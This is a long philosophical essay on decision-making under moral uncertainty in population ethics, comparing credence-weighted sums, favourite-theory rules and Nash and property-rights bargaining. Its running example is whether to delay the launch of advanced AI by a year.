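The procreation asymmetry is the view that we ought not to create people with bad lives but have no duty to create people with good ones. It is a view about what we may do, and it is unclear what number to give an act that is permitted but not required.

A couple can have no child, a child with a well-being of 50, or the same child with a well-being of 60. If only one of these lives is possible, they may either have the child or have no child. But if they are choosing between the two lives, they ought to choose 60. If "either is permissible" meant "equally valuable", both lives would have the same value as no child, and therefore the same value as each other. Hedden makes the same point with a choice between giving $1,000 to charity online, posting it so that it arrives later, and keeping it. Someone may think that keeping the money is permissible,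 but that if she gives, she should give online.

One option is to use the values that the view assigns to the outcomes. A person might think that creating a happy child makes the world better even though nobody has to do it. Her view then assigns the same values as the Total View, and the sum ignores the permission, even if she is certain of it. Another option is to give the two permissible acts equal value. Even a tiny credence in a rival theory can then decide between them. If having a happy child would make nobody else worse off, someone 99% sure that she has no duty to create happy people would have to create one because of her 1% credence in the Total View.

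MacAskill and colleagues reply that, on the most popular account of acts beyond duty, whether an act is required depends on something besides the strength of the reasons for it, such as whether the act deserves praise. The sum combines only the reasons. But which of the two treatments applies to the asymmetry depends on whether there is any reason to create a happy person.

Real choices have drawbacks, and these can stop a low credence from settling what to do. MacAskill and colleagues discuss a similar argument, that even slight credence in a duty to give to the poor should make us give, since everyone agrees that giving is permissible. They answer that anyone who doubts this duty should also think she may have more reason to spend the money on herself. Prospective parents likewise have reasons of their own, so what they should do depends on the credences and the stakes.

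Thomas takes a different approach and builds the permission into the comparison between options. Good new lives can offset a loss, by weighing against it until it no longer matters, but they can never make their own creation a duty. One version of his formula for the strength of the reasons to choose one option over another is:

**[gain to people in both options + reduction in bad new lives] offset by increase in good new lives**

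If Adam loses 5 and Eve comes to exist with a good life at 20, the bracket is −5. Eve's 20 can raise this to 0 but no further, so creating her is permissible but not required.

Uncertainty is a problem for simpler versions of the asymmetry. Suppose Eve would have a well-being of 100 if a coin lands heads or tails, and −1 in the very unlikely event that it lands on its edge. A rule that minimises expected harm forbids creating her, because it counts the tiny chance of a bad life and ignores the near certainty of a good one. Since anybody might have a bad life, that rule would forbid almost all births.

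Thomas avoids this with three principles. The first is that only each person's chances of faring in various ways matter. The second is that, in a given state of the world, it matters how many people fare in each way but not who they are. The third is that multiplying the number of people in the same situation makes no difference. Together they imply that we must treat creating two people at 10 and one at −1 like creating one person with a two-thirds chance of 10 and a one-third chance of −1. So if good lives can offset bad ones in a group, a chance of a good life can offset a chance of a bad one for a single person. Thomas proves that, at least in finite cases, verdicts about choices without uncertainty determine all the others.

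His principles leave two further questions open. The first is whether it is permissible to make existing people worse off in order to create good lives. Soft views permit this, while hard views do not. The second is whether someone choosing between creating one person at welfare level 1 and a different person at level 100 must create the person at 100. Wide views require this, while narrow views permit either choice.

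### Thornley's dilemma

Thornley argues that neither narrow nor wide views are satisfactory. Suppose we can create either Amy at welfare level 1 or Bobby at level 100. Narrow views permit either. Now suppose we can also create both, each at level 2. If creating Amy alone is still permissible, we may choose it even though creating both is better for her and also gives Bobby a good life. If creating both is permissible, we may give Bobby a life at level 2 when he could have had one at level 100. If only creating Bobby alone is permissible, then adding an option that we may not choose has made it wrong to create Amy alone.

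Wide views require creating Bobby rather than Amy in the original choice. But suppose that pulling one lever creates Amy, and pulling a second lever later prevents Bobby from existing. Each pull seems permissible, because nobody has to create a happy person. Yet pulling both has the same result as choosing Amy in the original choice, which wide views forbid. If pulling both is permissible, the same outcome would become wrong to bring about if the levers were tied together. If pulling both is wrong, a parent who had one child years ago may now be obliged to have another, because the second would be happier.

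In his paper on fission, Thornley argues that cases in which one person divides into two pose a further dilemma for both kinds of person-affecting view. Either these views face new versions of the problems they were meant to avoid, or they are less person-affecting than they seemed. Copying a scanned human mind could make such cases real.

These arguments are good reasons to lower one's credence in person-affecting views, but not to drop those views. Some people will find it easier to accept that an extra option changes what is permissible than to accept a duty to create happy people. Lowering the credence may also matter little, since in the calculations for the delay case the Total View determines the result of the sum even at a credence just under 1%.

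### Lexical and ordinal theories

On a lexical view, some goods take absolute priority over others. Thornley describes one that gives each population two numbers, the first for higher goods such as autonomy and meaning and the second for lower goods such as sensual pleasure. The second number matters only when two populations have the same first number. A population with some meaning in it is better than any number of people who have only mild pleasures, which avoids the repugnant conclusion.

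Lexical priority acts like an infinite stake in a sum. If a unit of pleasure is worth the same on the lexical view and the Total View, a one-in-a-billion credence in the lexical view is enough to favour giving one person a unit of meaning over creating a trillion years of pleasant life. No finite gain on the Total View can change this. Lexical views also violate Continuity, one of the axioms behind Riedener's theorem, because they imply that any chance of a higher good, however small, is better than any guaranteed amount of pleasure.

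MacAskill and colleagues also consider absolutism, on which some acts, such as lying, are wrong whatever the consequences. If lying is infinitely wrong on one theory and failing to lie to save lives is infinitely wrong on another, the sum contains infinities on both sides and is undefined. They think that giving all such theories zero credence would be overconfident, since no possible evidence could then change our minds.

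Thornley's work also suggests that lexical views deserve some credence. He argues that people who hold them must choose between two unpleasant claims, one of which is that a single good life can be better than any number of slightly worse good lives. But people who think that enough good lives can outweigh anything face a similar choice. One of their options is to accept that the pain of two hangnails can turn a long and turbulent life from good to bad.

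MacAskill and colleagues suggest matching the theories at the higher good, meaning, instead of the lower one. If a unit of meaning is worth the same on both theories, the Total View gives the trillion pleasant years enormous value on the scale that takes priority. A person unsure how to match the theories can divide her credence between the two methods. If she has 1% credence in the lexical view, and a pleasant year is worth one unit of meaning on the Total View, a credence of about one in a hundred trillion in the version of the Total View matched at meaning is enough to favour the pleasant years. The Total View then prevails, but only because of a credence even smaller than the 1% in the lexical view.

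They also suggest treating absolutism as ordinal, so that it ranks options without implying how far apart they are. For such theories they recommend the Borda rule, which scores each option by its place in every theory's ranking. In one simple form, an option gets a point from a theory for each option the theory ranks below it, and we weight those points by our credence in the theory.

In the earlier choice between Small, Happy and Large, with 40% credence in the Total View, 35% in the Average View and 25% in presentism, voting in pairs produced a cycle. The Borda rule gives Happy 1.10 points, Large 1.05 and Small 0.85, so Happy wins. Now suppose we add a copy of Large in which existing people are at 10.9 instead of 11. The copy ranks just below Large on all three theories. Large then gets 2.05 points and Happy 1.45, so adding an option that nobody should choose changes the winner. The rule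 prevents infinite stakes, but it also ignores whether a loss is large or small, even on theories that measure this.

### The delay case on fuller person-affecting views

Most of the calculations so far have used presentism to represent person-affecting views because it keeps the arithmetic simple, but few people accept its indifference to future misery. Thomas's four views are closer to what people who hold the asymmetry believe. The table below shows what his formulas imply about the one-year delay. The last column assumes that a thousandth of future life-years belong to miserable lives, that each of those years is as bad as an ordinary year is good, and that the delay turns a tenth of the miserable lives into good ones.

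| View | Waiting only reduces extinction risk | It also makes future lives 0.1% better | It also prevents a tenth of future misery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, soft | Either permitted | Either permitted | Wait |
| Narrow, hard | Launch now | Launch now | Wait |
| Wide, soft | Either permitted | Wait | Wait |
| Wide, hard | Launch now | Wait | Wait |

If waiting only reduces the risk of extinction, hard views favour launching now by the same 5.9 × 10¹⁰ life-years as presentism does, so the 0.84% threshold is unchanged.

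Soft views, which permit either option, are harder to fit into a credence-weighted sum. If the permission counts as zero, any credence in the Total View favours waiting. If the permission is meant to still apply under moral uncertainty, a decision-maker may launch now even with substantial credence in the Total View. The sum does not determine which treatment is right, and many people who think creating happy people is neutral have probably never considered the question.

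The other two columns matter more for setting priorities. On wide views, an improvement of about one part in 100,000 in the average quality of future lives is enough to outweigh what existing people lose by waiting. On narrow views, preventing an equally small amount of misery, relative to all future well-being, is enough. Thomas finds a similar pattern in a choice between doing nothing, removing a risk of extinction, and improving a populous but drab future in which many lives are bad. Doing nothing is wrong on all four views, but none requires removing the extinction risk rather than improving the future. A person who holds the asymmetry can therefore reject the Total View's case for preventing extinction and still have strong reason to make sure a future shaped by AI does not go badly for those who live in it.

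## Rules that need no common scale

Range and variance normalisation are substitutes for an exchange rate between theories. Other rules need neither normalisation nor an exchange rate, so a person who follows them never has to say how much a presentist life-year is worth on the Total View. Arrow's theorem implies that each of these rules violates at least one of the theorem's conditions.

### Ignoring moral doubt

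The simplest way to avoid comparing theories is to deny that moral doubts affect what anyone ought to do. Elizabeth Harman, Brian Weatherson and Brian Hedden have all defended versions of this view. Hedden distinguishes an objective "ought", which depends on the facts, from a subjective "ought", which depends on a person's beliefs about the facts. A "super-subjective" ought would also depend on her credences in moral theories, and Hedden tentatively suggests that moral philosophy has no use for one.

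Hedden starts from the reasons for having a subjective ought. Suppose someone gives a friend pills for a headache, reasonably believing they are painkillers, but they are rat poison. Objectively, she ought not to have done it. But she had no way of knowing that, so she couldn't have used the objective ought to guide her choice, and nobody would blame her. Hedden doubts that moral ignorance is like this. If people can discover the basic moral truths by reflection alone, nobody lacks the evidence for them, however hard they are to see. Harman holds that people can even be blameworthy for having false moral beliefs.

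In the one-year delay case, a sceptic of this kind still counts the 10% risk of extinction and the deaths during the year, but ignores credences in the rival moral theories. For this sceptic, if the Total View is true, a person ought to wait even if she is 99% sure of presentism. That is little help to someone who has to choose this year, because philosophers have disagreed about which theory is true for half a century. Hedden grants that moral truths may not be obvious, but sees no clear reason to want an "ought" that depends only on obvious things.

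The position has its worst result in Susan's case, where it implies that she ought not to split the dose because she knows that splitting it is not the best option on either theory. Hedden mentions a less radical view that would let her split it, namely that there may be facts about what morally uncertain people ought to do, even if no general formula captures them.

### Following one theory

A person who follows My Favourite Theory chooses an option permitted by the theory in which she has most credence. *In defence of my favourite theory* (Gustafsson and Torpman 2014) argues that this rule gives consistent choices over time without comparing value between theories. It also argues that the rule's main rivals either need such comparisons or expose people to money pumps, series of trades that leave someone worse off by her own standards.

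The vote by credence between Small, Happy and Large shows how a money pump works. Someone who follows the vote and starts with Happy would pay a little to exchange it for Large, pay again to exchange Large for Small, and pay a third time to get Happy back. If she had followed the Total View, the theory in which she has the most credence (40%), she would have stopped at Large.

The main drawback of following one's favourite theory is that the answer depends on what counts as one theory. Suppose a person has 40% credence in the Total View, 30% in presentism and 30% in necessitarianism. Her favourite is the Total View, so she waits a year. But presentism and necessitarianism both favour launching now, by nearly the same amount. If she counts them as two versions of one person-affecting theory, that theory has 60% of her credence and she launches now, although none of her beliefs has changed.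 She could equally well divide the Total View into a version that counts digital minds and one that doesn't.

In an extreme example from Harry Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, a person has 1% credence in each of 98 theories that rank option A best and option B worst, and 2% credence in one theory that ranks them the other way round. If she follows her favourite theory, she must choose B, although she is 98% sure that it is the worst option.

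She could instead choose the option most likely to be best. In the delay case, she would launch now, however she counts the theories. But when she chooses between two options at a time, this rule is the same as the vote by credence and can produce the same cycles. Neither rule would let Susan split the dose.

### Credence in values instead of theories

Carr (2020), in *Normative uncertainty without theories*, keeps the rule of maximising expected value but tries to avoid comparing theories. She proposes that a person divide their credence among hypotheses about how much value each option has, whatever value turns out to consist in. The person then calculates expected value from these amounts rather than from the value each theory assigns.

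In the delay case, this could look like a calculation that needs no exchange rate. Someone might have 90% credence that a future life-year has no value and 10% credence that it has the same value as a life-year for an existing person. The expected value of a future life-year is then a tenth of the value of an existing person's, which is easily enough to favour waiting.

Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*, replies that the difficulty of comparing value is not specific to theories, because the person still has to justify the comparisons that her hypotheses contain. In the example, she has assumed that an existing person's life-year is worth the same whether or not future life-years count, which amounts to assuming the natural rate. Aboodi thinks that people can still use Carr's method, but it does not make the comparisons easier to justify. Someone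 torn between the Total View and the Average View would still have to decide how much value a rise in the average has.

### From a parliament to a bargain

Nick Bostrom and others have suggested imagining a moral parliament, in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. If the delegates simply voted on the delay, the result would be another vote by credence. The idea is more interesting if they can make deals, giving way on questions that matter little to them in return for support on questions that matter more. But the proposal does not specify what deals they would make, so it is hard to say what the parliament would decide.

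Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, drop the voting and make the deals precise. They use a solution to bargaining problems that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. Each theory has an imaginary representative who wants only what is best on that theory. The procedure is:

- Work out what each option is worth on each theory, including lotteries between options.
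- Decide what would happen if the representatives made no deal. Call this outcome d.
- Discard any option that is worse than d on some theory.
- For each remaining option, raise its gain over d on each theory to the power of the credence in that theory, and multiply the results. Choose the option with the highest product.

For two theories the product is:

**[V₁(A) − V₁(d)]^C(T₁) × [V₂(A) − V₂(d)]^C(T₂)**

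The rule needs no exchange rate. Multiplying all of one theory's values by a million multiplies every option's product by the same number, so the ranking stays the same. Adding a constant to a theory's values also changes nothing, because it cancels out when d is subtracted.

The exponents also solve the counting problem. For any gain x, x^0.3 × x^0.3 = x^0.6, so two identical theories, each with 30% credence, together have the same influence as one theory with 60%. In the delay case, it therefore hardly matters whether presentism and necessitarianism count as one theory or two.

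### Delay and medicine in one deal

Suppose a government has to decide whether to delay advanced AI and whether to fund medicine for existing people. Its choices are worth the following amounts, with each column on its own scale:

| Package | Total View | Presentism |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Delay only | +10 | −3 |
| Medicine only | −1 | +4 |
| Both | +9 | +1 |

Suppose the credences are equal and the outcome without a deal is "neither". The totalist, who represents the Total View, would refuse a deal for medicine alone, and the presentist would refuse one for delay alone. Both would accept delay and medicine together, but that package gives the totalist nearly everything she could hope for and the presentist very little.

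A lottery is more balanced. If the government does both with probability q, and otherwise funds medicine only, the totalist's expected gain is 10q − 1 and the presentist's is 4 − 3q. With equal credences, the best lottery is the one that makes the ordinary product of the gains as large as possible:

**(10q − 1) × (4 − 3q) = −30q² + 43q − 4**

This is highest when q is 43/60, so the government should do both with a probability of about 72% and fund medicine alone with a probability of about 28%. The expected gains are then about 6.2 and 1.85.

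The next table compares this rule with the credence-weighted sum, first in the original units and then with presentism's values multiplied by a million.

| Credence in the Total View | Nash bargain | Sum, units as given | Sum, presentism × 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Both 22%, medicine only 78% | Medicine only | Medicine only |
| 50% | Both 72%, medicine only 28% | Both | Medicine only |
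| 90% | Both | Delay only | Medicine only |
| 99% | Both 84%, delay only 16% | Delay only | Medicine only |

The multiplication changes the result of the sum in three of the four rows but doesn't change the result of the bargain in any of them. Even at 99% credence in the Total View, the bargain gives existing people some protection.

### What happens if there is no deal

When a union and an employer fail to agree, there is a strike, and everyone knows roughly what that involves, but nothing comparable happens when imaginary representatives inside one person's head fail to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt accept that the no-deal outcome has no obvious basis in fact, and they suggest choosing whichever one makes the rule work well.

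There are several candidates for the no-deal outcome, and they give similar answers in the two-issue example. If no deal means that the government adopts neither policy, the chance that it adopts both is 72%. If no deal means a coin toss between each theory's favourite package, the chance is 86%. If each representative expects her own theory's worst result without a deal, the government is certain to adopt both.

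In the one-year delay case, the choice of no-deal outcome can settle everything:

| What happens without a deal | What the bargain recommends |
|---|---|
| Each theory gets the worse of its two results | A lottery in which the chance of waiting equals the credence in the Total View |
| Nobody ever launches | Wait if credence in the Total View is above about 71%; otherwise launch now |
| The launch goes ahead now | Launch now |
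| The launch waits a year | Wait |

The 71% threshold is the same as the one range normalisation gave when never launching was an option, because the product depends on the percentage by which waiting changes each theory's gain over never launching.

The results in the last two rows hold at any credences above zero. If the launch goes ahead unless the representatives agree otherwise, the presentist already has what she wants and can refuse every offer. Doing nothing means launching for a company with a launch date, but waiting for a regulator whose approval the company needs. Two people with identical beliefs could therefore reach opposite conclusions if one works for the company and the other for the regulator.

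The no-deal outcome also gives each theory a veto, however improbable that theory is. In the two-issue example, the totalist is worse off than with no deal unless the chance of doing both is at least 10%. A government with a one-in-a-billion credence in the Total View must therefore still delay AI with a probability of 10%, whereas a government with no credence in it should fund medicine and not delay AI. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say that the rule resists fanaticism better than the sum does, but not completely, partly because of this kind of veto.

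Greaves and Cotton-Barratt make the bargaining rule less sensitive to irrelevant options by removing any option that is worse than another on every theory before setting the no-deal outcome. In their example, a grantmaker unsure whether animals matter receives a proposal to inject rats with randomly chosen chemicals, which is worse than another proposal on each of his theories. It would be strange if this proposal changed how he ranked the rest, and removing it first prevents that. They point out that the same precaution works for range and variance normalisation.

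### Which issues to settle together

If the government takes its two issues separately, the presentist vetoes the delay and the totalist vetoes the medicine. The government then does neither, although each representative would prefer doing both. A credence-weighted sum avoids this when the value of a package is the sum of the values of its parts. At equal credence, with the units as given, the delay and the medicine each pass separately, so the government still does both.

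Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give a similar case. Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give a million dollars either to homeless people or to reducing extinction risk. She divides her credence equally between a total utilitarian theory and common-sense morality. On the utilitarian theory, it is slightly better to kill the one and much better to reduce extinction risk. On common-sense morality, it is slightly better to help homeless people and much worse to kill. Suppose each theory's no-deal outcome is its worst result. Jenny then tosses a coin for each question if she takes them separately, but if she takes them together, she lets the two die and gives the money to reducing extinction risk, a combination worth 9 out of a possible 10 on each theory.

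Considering all of a person's choices together would solve the problem in principle. But nobody can plan for every choice she will ever face, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt regard any smaller grouping as arbitrary.

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) disagree in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, saying that a person's options are the plans she can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide both questions at once, so she should. This view works well in the small cases, but it makes the right answer depend on how much someone can plan at once. An official who could settle delay and medicine together might lose track when chips, export rules and pensions are added, and the best package might need all five.

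Lloyd's solution is to let representatives make contracts about future choices. In one of his examples, a person with equal credence in two theories has 100 units of money to spend now and expects another 100 later. One decision matters much more under the first theory, and the other matters much more under the second. If the representatives divide the money equally each time, each gets 750 units of value. If each controls the whole budget for the decision that matters more to her, each gets 1,100. The representatives can also make conditional contracts when they are unsure which choices will arise. Conditional contracts are closer to how people plan, but they make the calculation very hard to do for a real life.

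### Splitting a budget

Lloyd calls his rule the property rights theory. Each representative starts by owning a share of the person's resources equal to the person's credence in her theory. She can spend her share as she likes, trade it, or make contracts with the other representatives. The person then carries out the combined spending.

Suppose a banker has 60% credence in a theory on which her donations should go to global health, and 40% in one on which they should go to future generations. If the theories' representatives have nothing to gain from trading, she gives 60% of the money to global health and 40% to future generations. Maximizing a credence-weighted sum would rarely produce this split. For example, if each theory values a dollar for its own cause five times as much as a dollar for the other, and the theories' units are equal, each dollar does more expected good in global health,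 so all the money goes there.

The Nash rule doesn't reliably give a 60–40 split either. Suppose that if the representatives can't agree, a lottery decides which of them spends the whole budget, and each one's chance of winning equals the credence in her theory. If the health theory is averse to risk, its representative will accept less to avoid the lottery. In one of Lloyd's examples, her share falls from 60% to about half. Lloyd sees no reason why a theory should get less money because it is averse to risk. In his own method for settling trades, the representatives lower their demands step by step until they can all accept the same deal. The method uses only the order in which each representative ranks the deals.

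Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant combine the same starting shares with Nash's solution, and credence enters through the shares rather than through exponents. This brings back the counting problem, as the two-issue example shows when credences are equal and the no-deal outcome is a coin toss between the two theories' top-ranked packages. Splitting presentism into two identical theories with 25% credence each lowers the chance of doing both from 86% to 76%, because presentism's gain now counts twice in the product that Nash's solution maximises.

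Trade matters most when the theories' representatives would otherwise fund opposing programmes. In the paper's main example, a donor gives equal credence to total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, the view that it is seriously wrong to create people. The total utilitarian representative would fund fertility treatment and the anti-natalist one contraception, and the two programmes would cancel out. Both think malaria nets do some good, so they agree to spend everything on nets. Toby Ord has defended similar deals between people with different moral views, which he calls moral trade.

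AI policy offers the same opportunity. Suppose a donor with 40% credence in the Total View and 60% in presentism divides $10 million in those proportions between an imagined representative of each theory. The totalist would spend $4 million campaigning for a year's delay, and the presentist would spend $6 million campaigning against it. Safety research that lowered the risk at launch without delaying it would be good on both theories. But the presentist has more money, so she will agree to fund the research instead only if it is worth more to her than winning the campaign.

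Some large donors already divide their money in roughly this way. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy allocates some money to each of several worldviews, which combine moral positions with factual ones, and calls this worldview diversification. Kaczmarek and colleagues consider its stated rationale somewhat imprecise, and note that philosophers have hardly examined the practice. A funder who took this approach could support both AI safety and global health, even if one of them did far more expected good on every exchange rate she thought plausible.

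That result is odd, and the main argument for it is that splitting seems right. Lloyd admits that similar intuitions mislead investors. People whose pension provider offers four bond funds and one stock fund often put four-fifths of their savings into bonds, but four-fifths into stocks when the numbers are reversed. But he reports that his intuition about charity survives reflection much better than any he has about investment. Readers without that intuition have less reason to accept the rule.

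### Choices that do not divide

Money and time are easy to divide. If the value of a delay rises in proportion to its length, a person with 40% credence in the Total View could wait 40% of a year, or just under five months. Giving each representative a share works less well when the only options are launching now or next year.

Lloyd suggests giving each representative lottery tickets in proportion to the credence in their theory. The winner decides, but the representatives can make contracts before the draw. This works in Susan's case, because both representatives agree in advance to split the dose. With equal credences, a draw between treating Anne and treating Charlotte has an expected value of 25 if Charlotte's welfare counts for nothing and 75 if it counts fully. Splitting the dose gives 49 and 98.

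In the delay case there is no such compromise. Someone with 40% credence in the Total View and the rest in presentism would decide by a random draw, with a 40% chance of waiting and a 60% chance of launching. Few people would want to settle the timing of advanced AI this way. Kaczmarek and colleagues consider a person with 10% credence that she should push a man in front of a trolley to save two others. They disagree among themselves about whether a 10% chance of pushing him is acceptable.

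They therefore offer a second version, in which the person takes whichever option the lottery would be most likely to select. Under this version, she doesn't push the man, and she launches now. But when the representatives can't reach a deal, this is the same as choosing the option most likely to be best, regardless of the stakes.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt have a deeper objection to the lotteries. Many donors who are unsure whether to help poor people or animals want to divide their money between the two. Dividing it satisfies the Nash rule. But if the value of each cause rises in proportion to its funding, a weighted coin toss that sends everything to one cause satisfies the rule equally well, because the rule depends only on the expected value on each theory. Most people who want to compromise would not be satisfied with the coin toss, so the rule does not really explain why they want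 to compromise.

The tickets are more useful for soft person-affecting views, on which both launching and waiting are permissible. Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss a man who is confident that he may either buy a car or give the money to charity, but has some credence in a theory that requires giving. On their rule, he has to give only the share allotted to the stricter theory. Similarly, a person with 30% credence in the Total View and 70% in a soft view would have to give waiting a 30% chance and could assign the other 70% to either option. Under a credence-weighted sum that counts the permission as zero, her 30% credence in the Total View would oblige her to wait.

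### What happens to the stakes

If a rule gives the same answer when one theory's values are multiplied by a million, its answer also won't change if that theory really does have a million times more at stake. Lloyd considers a person who moves her credence from one theory to a version of it on which everything matters a hundred times as much. His rule gives her the same answer before and after. He replies that the two versions don't really differ in how much things matter, because comparisons of value make sense only within a theory.

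He says this even about theories that differ only in whose welfare counts, where MacAskill and colleagues find the comparison obvious. Lloyd answers that one could say a theory on which only humans count gives them more weight than a theory that also counts animals. The same reply would apply to presentism and the Total View. But anyone who accepts the natural rate between those two discards information by using a rule that ignores it.

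Some sensitivity to stakes remains, because a representative can still tell which decisions matter most on her own theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call these intratheoretic stakes. The totalist in the two-issue example gives up 1 unit on medicine to gain 10 on delay, and she needs no exchange rate between theories to see that she benefits. When a person faces a single choice between two options, the representatives have nothing to trade, so this sensitivity disappears.

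In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of the sum, though they named fanaticism as the most plausible reason for preferring bargaining. In the published version of 2024, as Kaczmarek and colleagues quote it, they judged bargaining neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior.

### Sharing a very large future

The case for bargaining is strongest when there is a lot to share. On Bostrom's estimates, one of the Virgo Supercluster's 10¹³ stars would be more than enough for everyone alive today. If the two theories had equal credence, the presentist would start with half the stars, need almost none of them, and trade the others for things she wanted more, such as a safer launch.

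A credence-weighted sum might not leave existing people even one star. By Bostrom's figures, a star could power about 10²⁵ digital minds at once. If their lives are as good as human ones and a life-year is worth the same on both theories, a credence in the Total View of about one in a quadrillion is enough to give that star to the digital minds. Under the Nash rule, the presentist would keep the star, and the totalist would give up one part in ten trillion. This seems a much better outcome, and it doesn't depend on whether presentism is probable.

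Similar deals could cover the delay itself. In the one-year delay case, each existing person loses about 7.4 expected life-years by waiting. If life after the launch lasted 1,408 years on average instead of 1,400, waiting would be no worse for existing people overall. That would require cutting the annual risk of death from 0.0714% to 0.0710%, and the totalist could easily offer to spend more on their safety in return for a delay. The people who die during the year would still get nothing. Under presentism, gains to others can make up for this, but they might not under a view on which each person has a separate claim.

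The deal also has to last, but under Lloyd's rule a person's later credences determine what her representatives owe each other, because he thinks it wrong for her past beliefs to keep governing her. If she lost confidence in presentism during the year, the promised protection could lapse after existing people had already lost out by waiting.

Representatives of other theories would ask for a different kind of future rather than a share of the stars. If the total number of future life-years is fixed, the Total View is indifferent between many lives of 70 years and fewer lives of 1,400, while the Average View and a critical-level view with α at 100 both favour the longer lives. The totalist could agree to longer lives without giving up anything she values, and both other representatives would then support reducing extinction risk. An anti-natalist would be much harder to satisfy, since she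 would count every life in the totalist's share as a loss.
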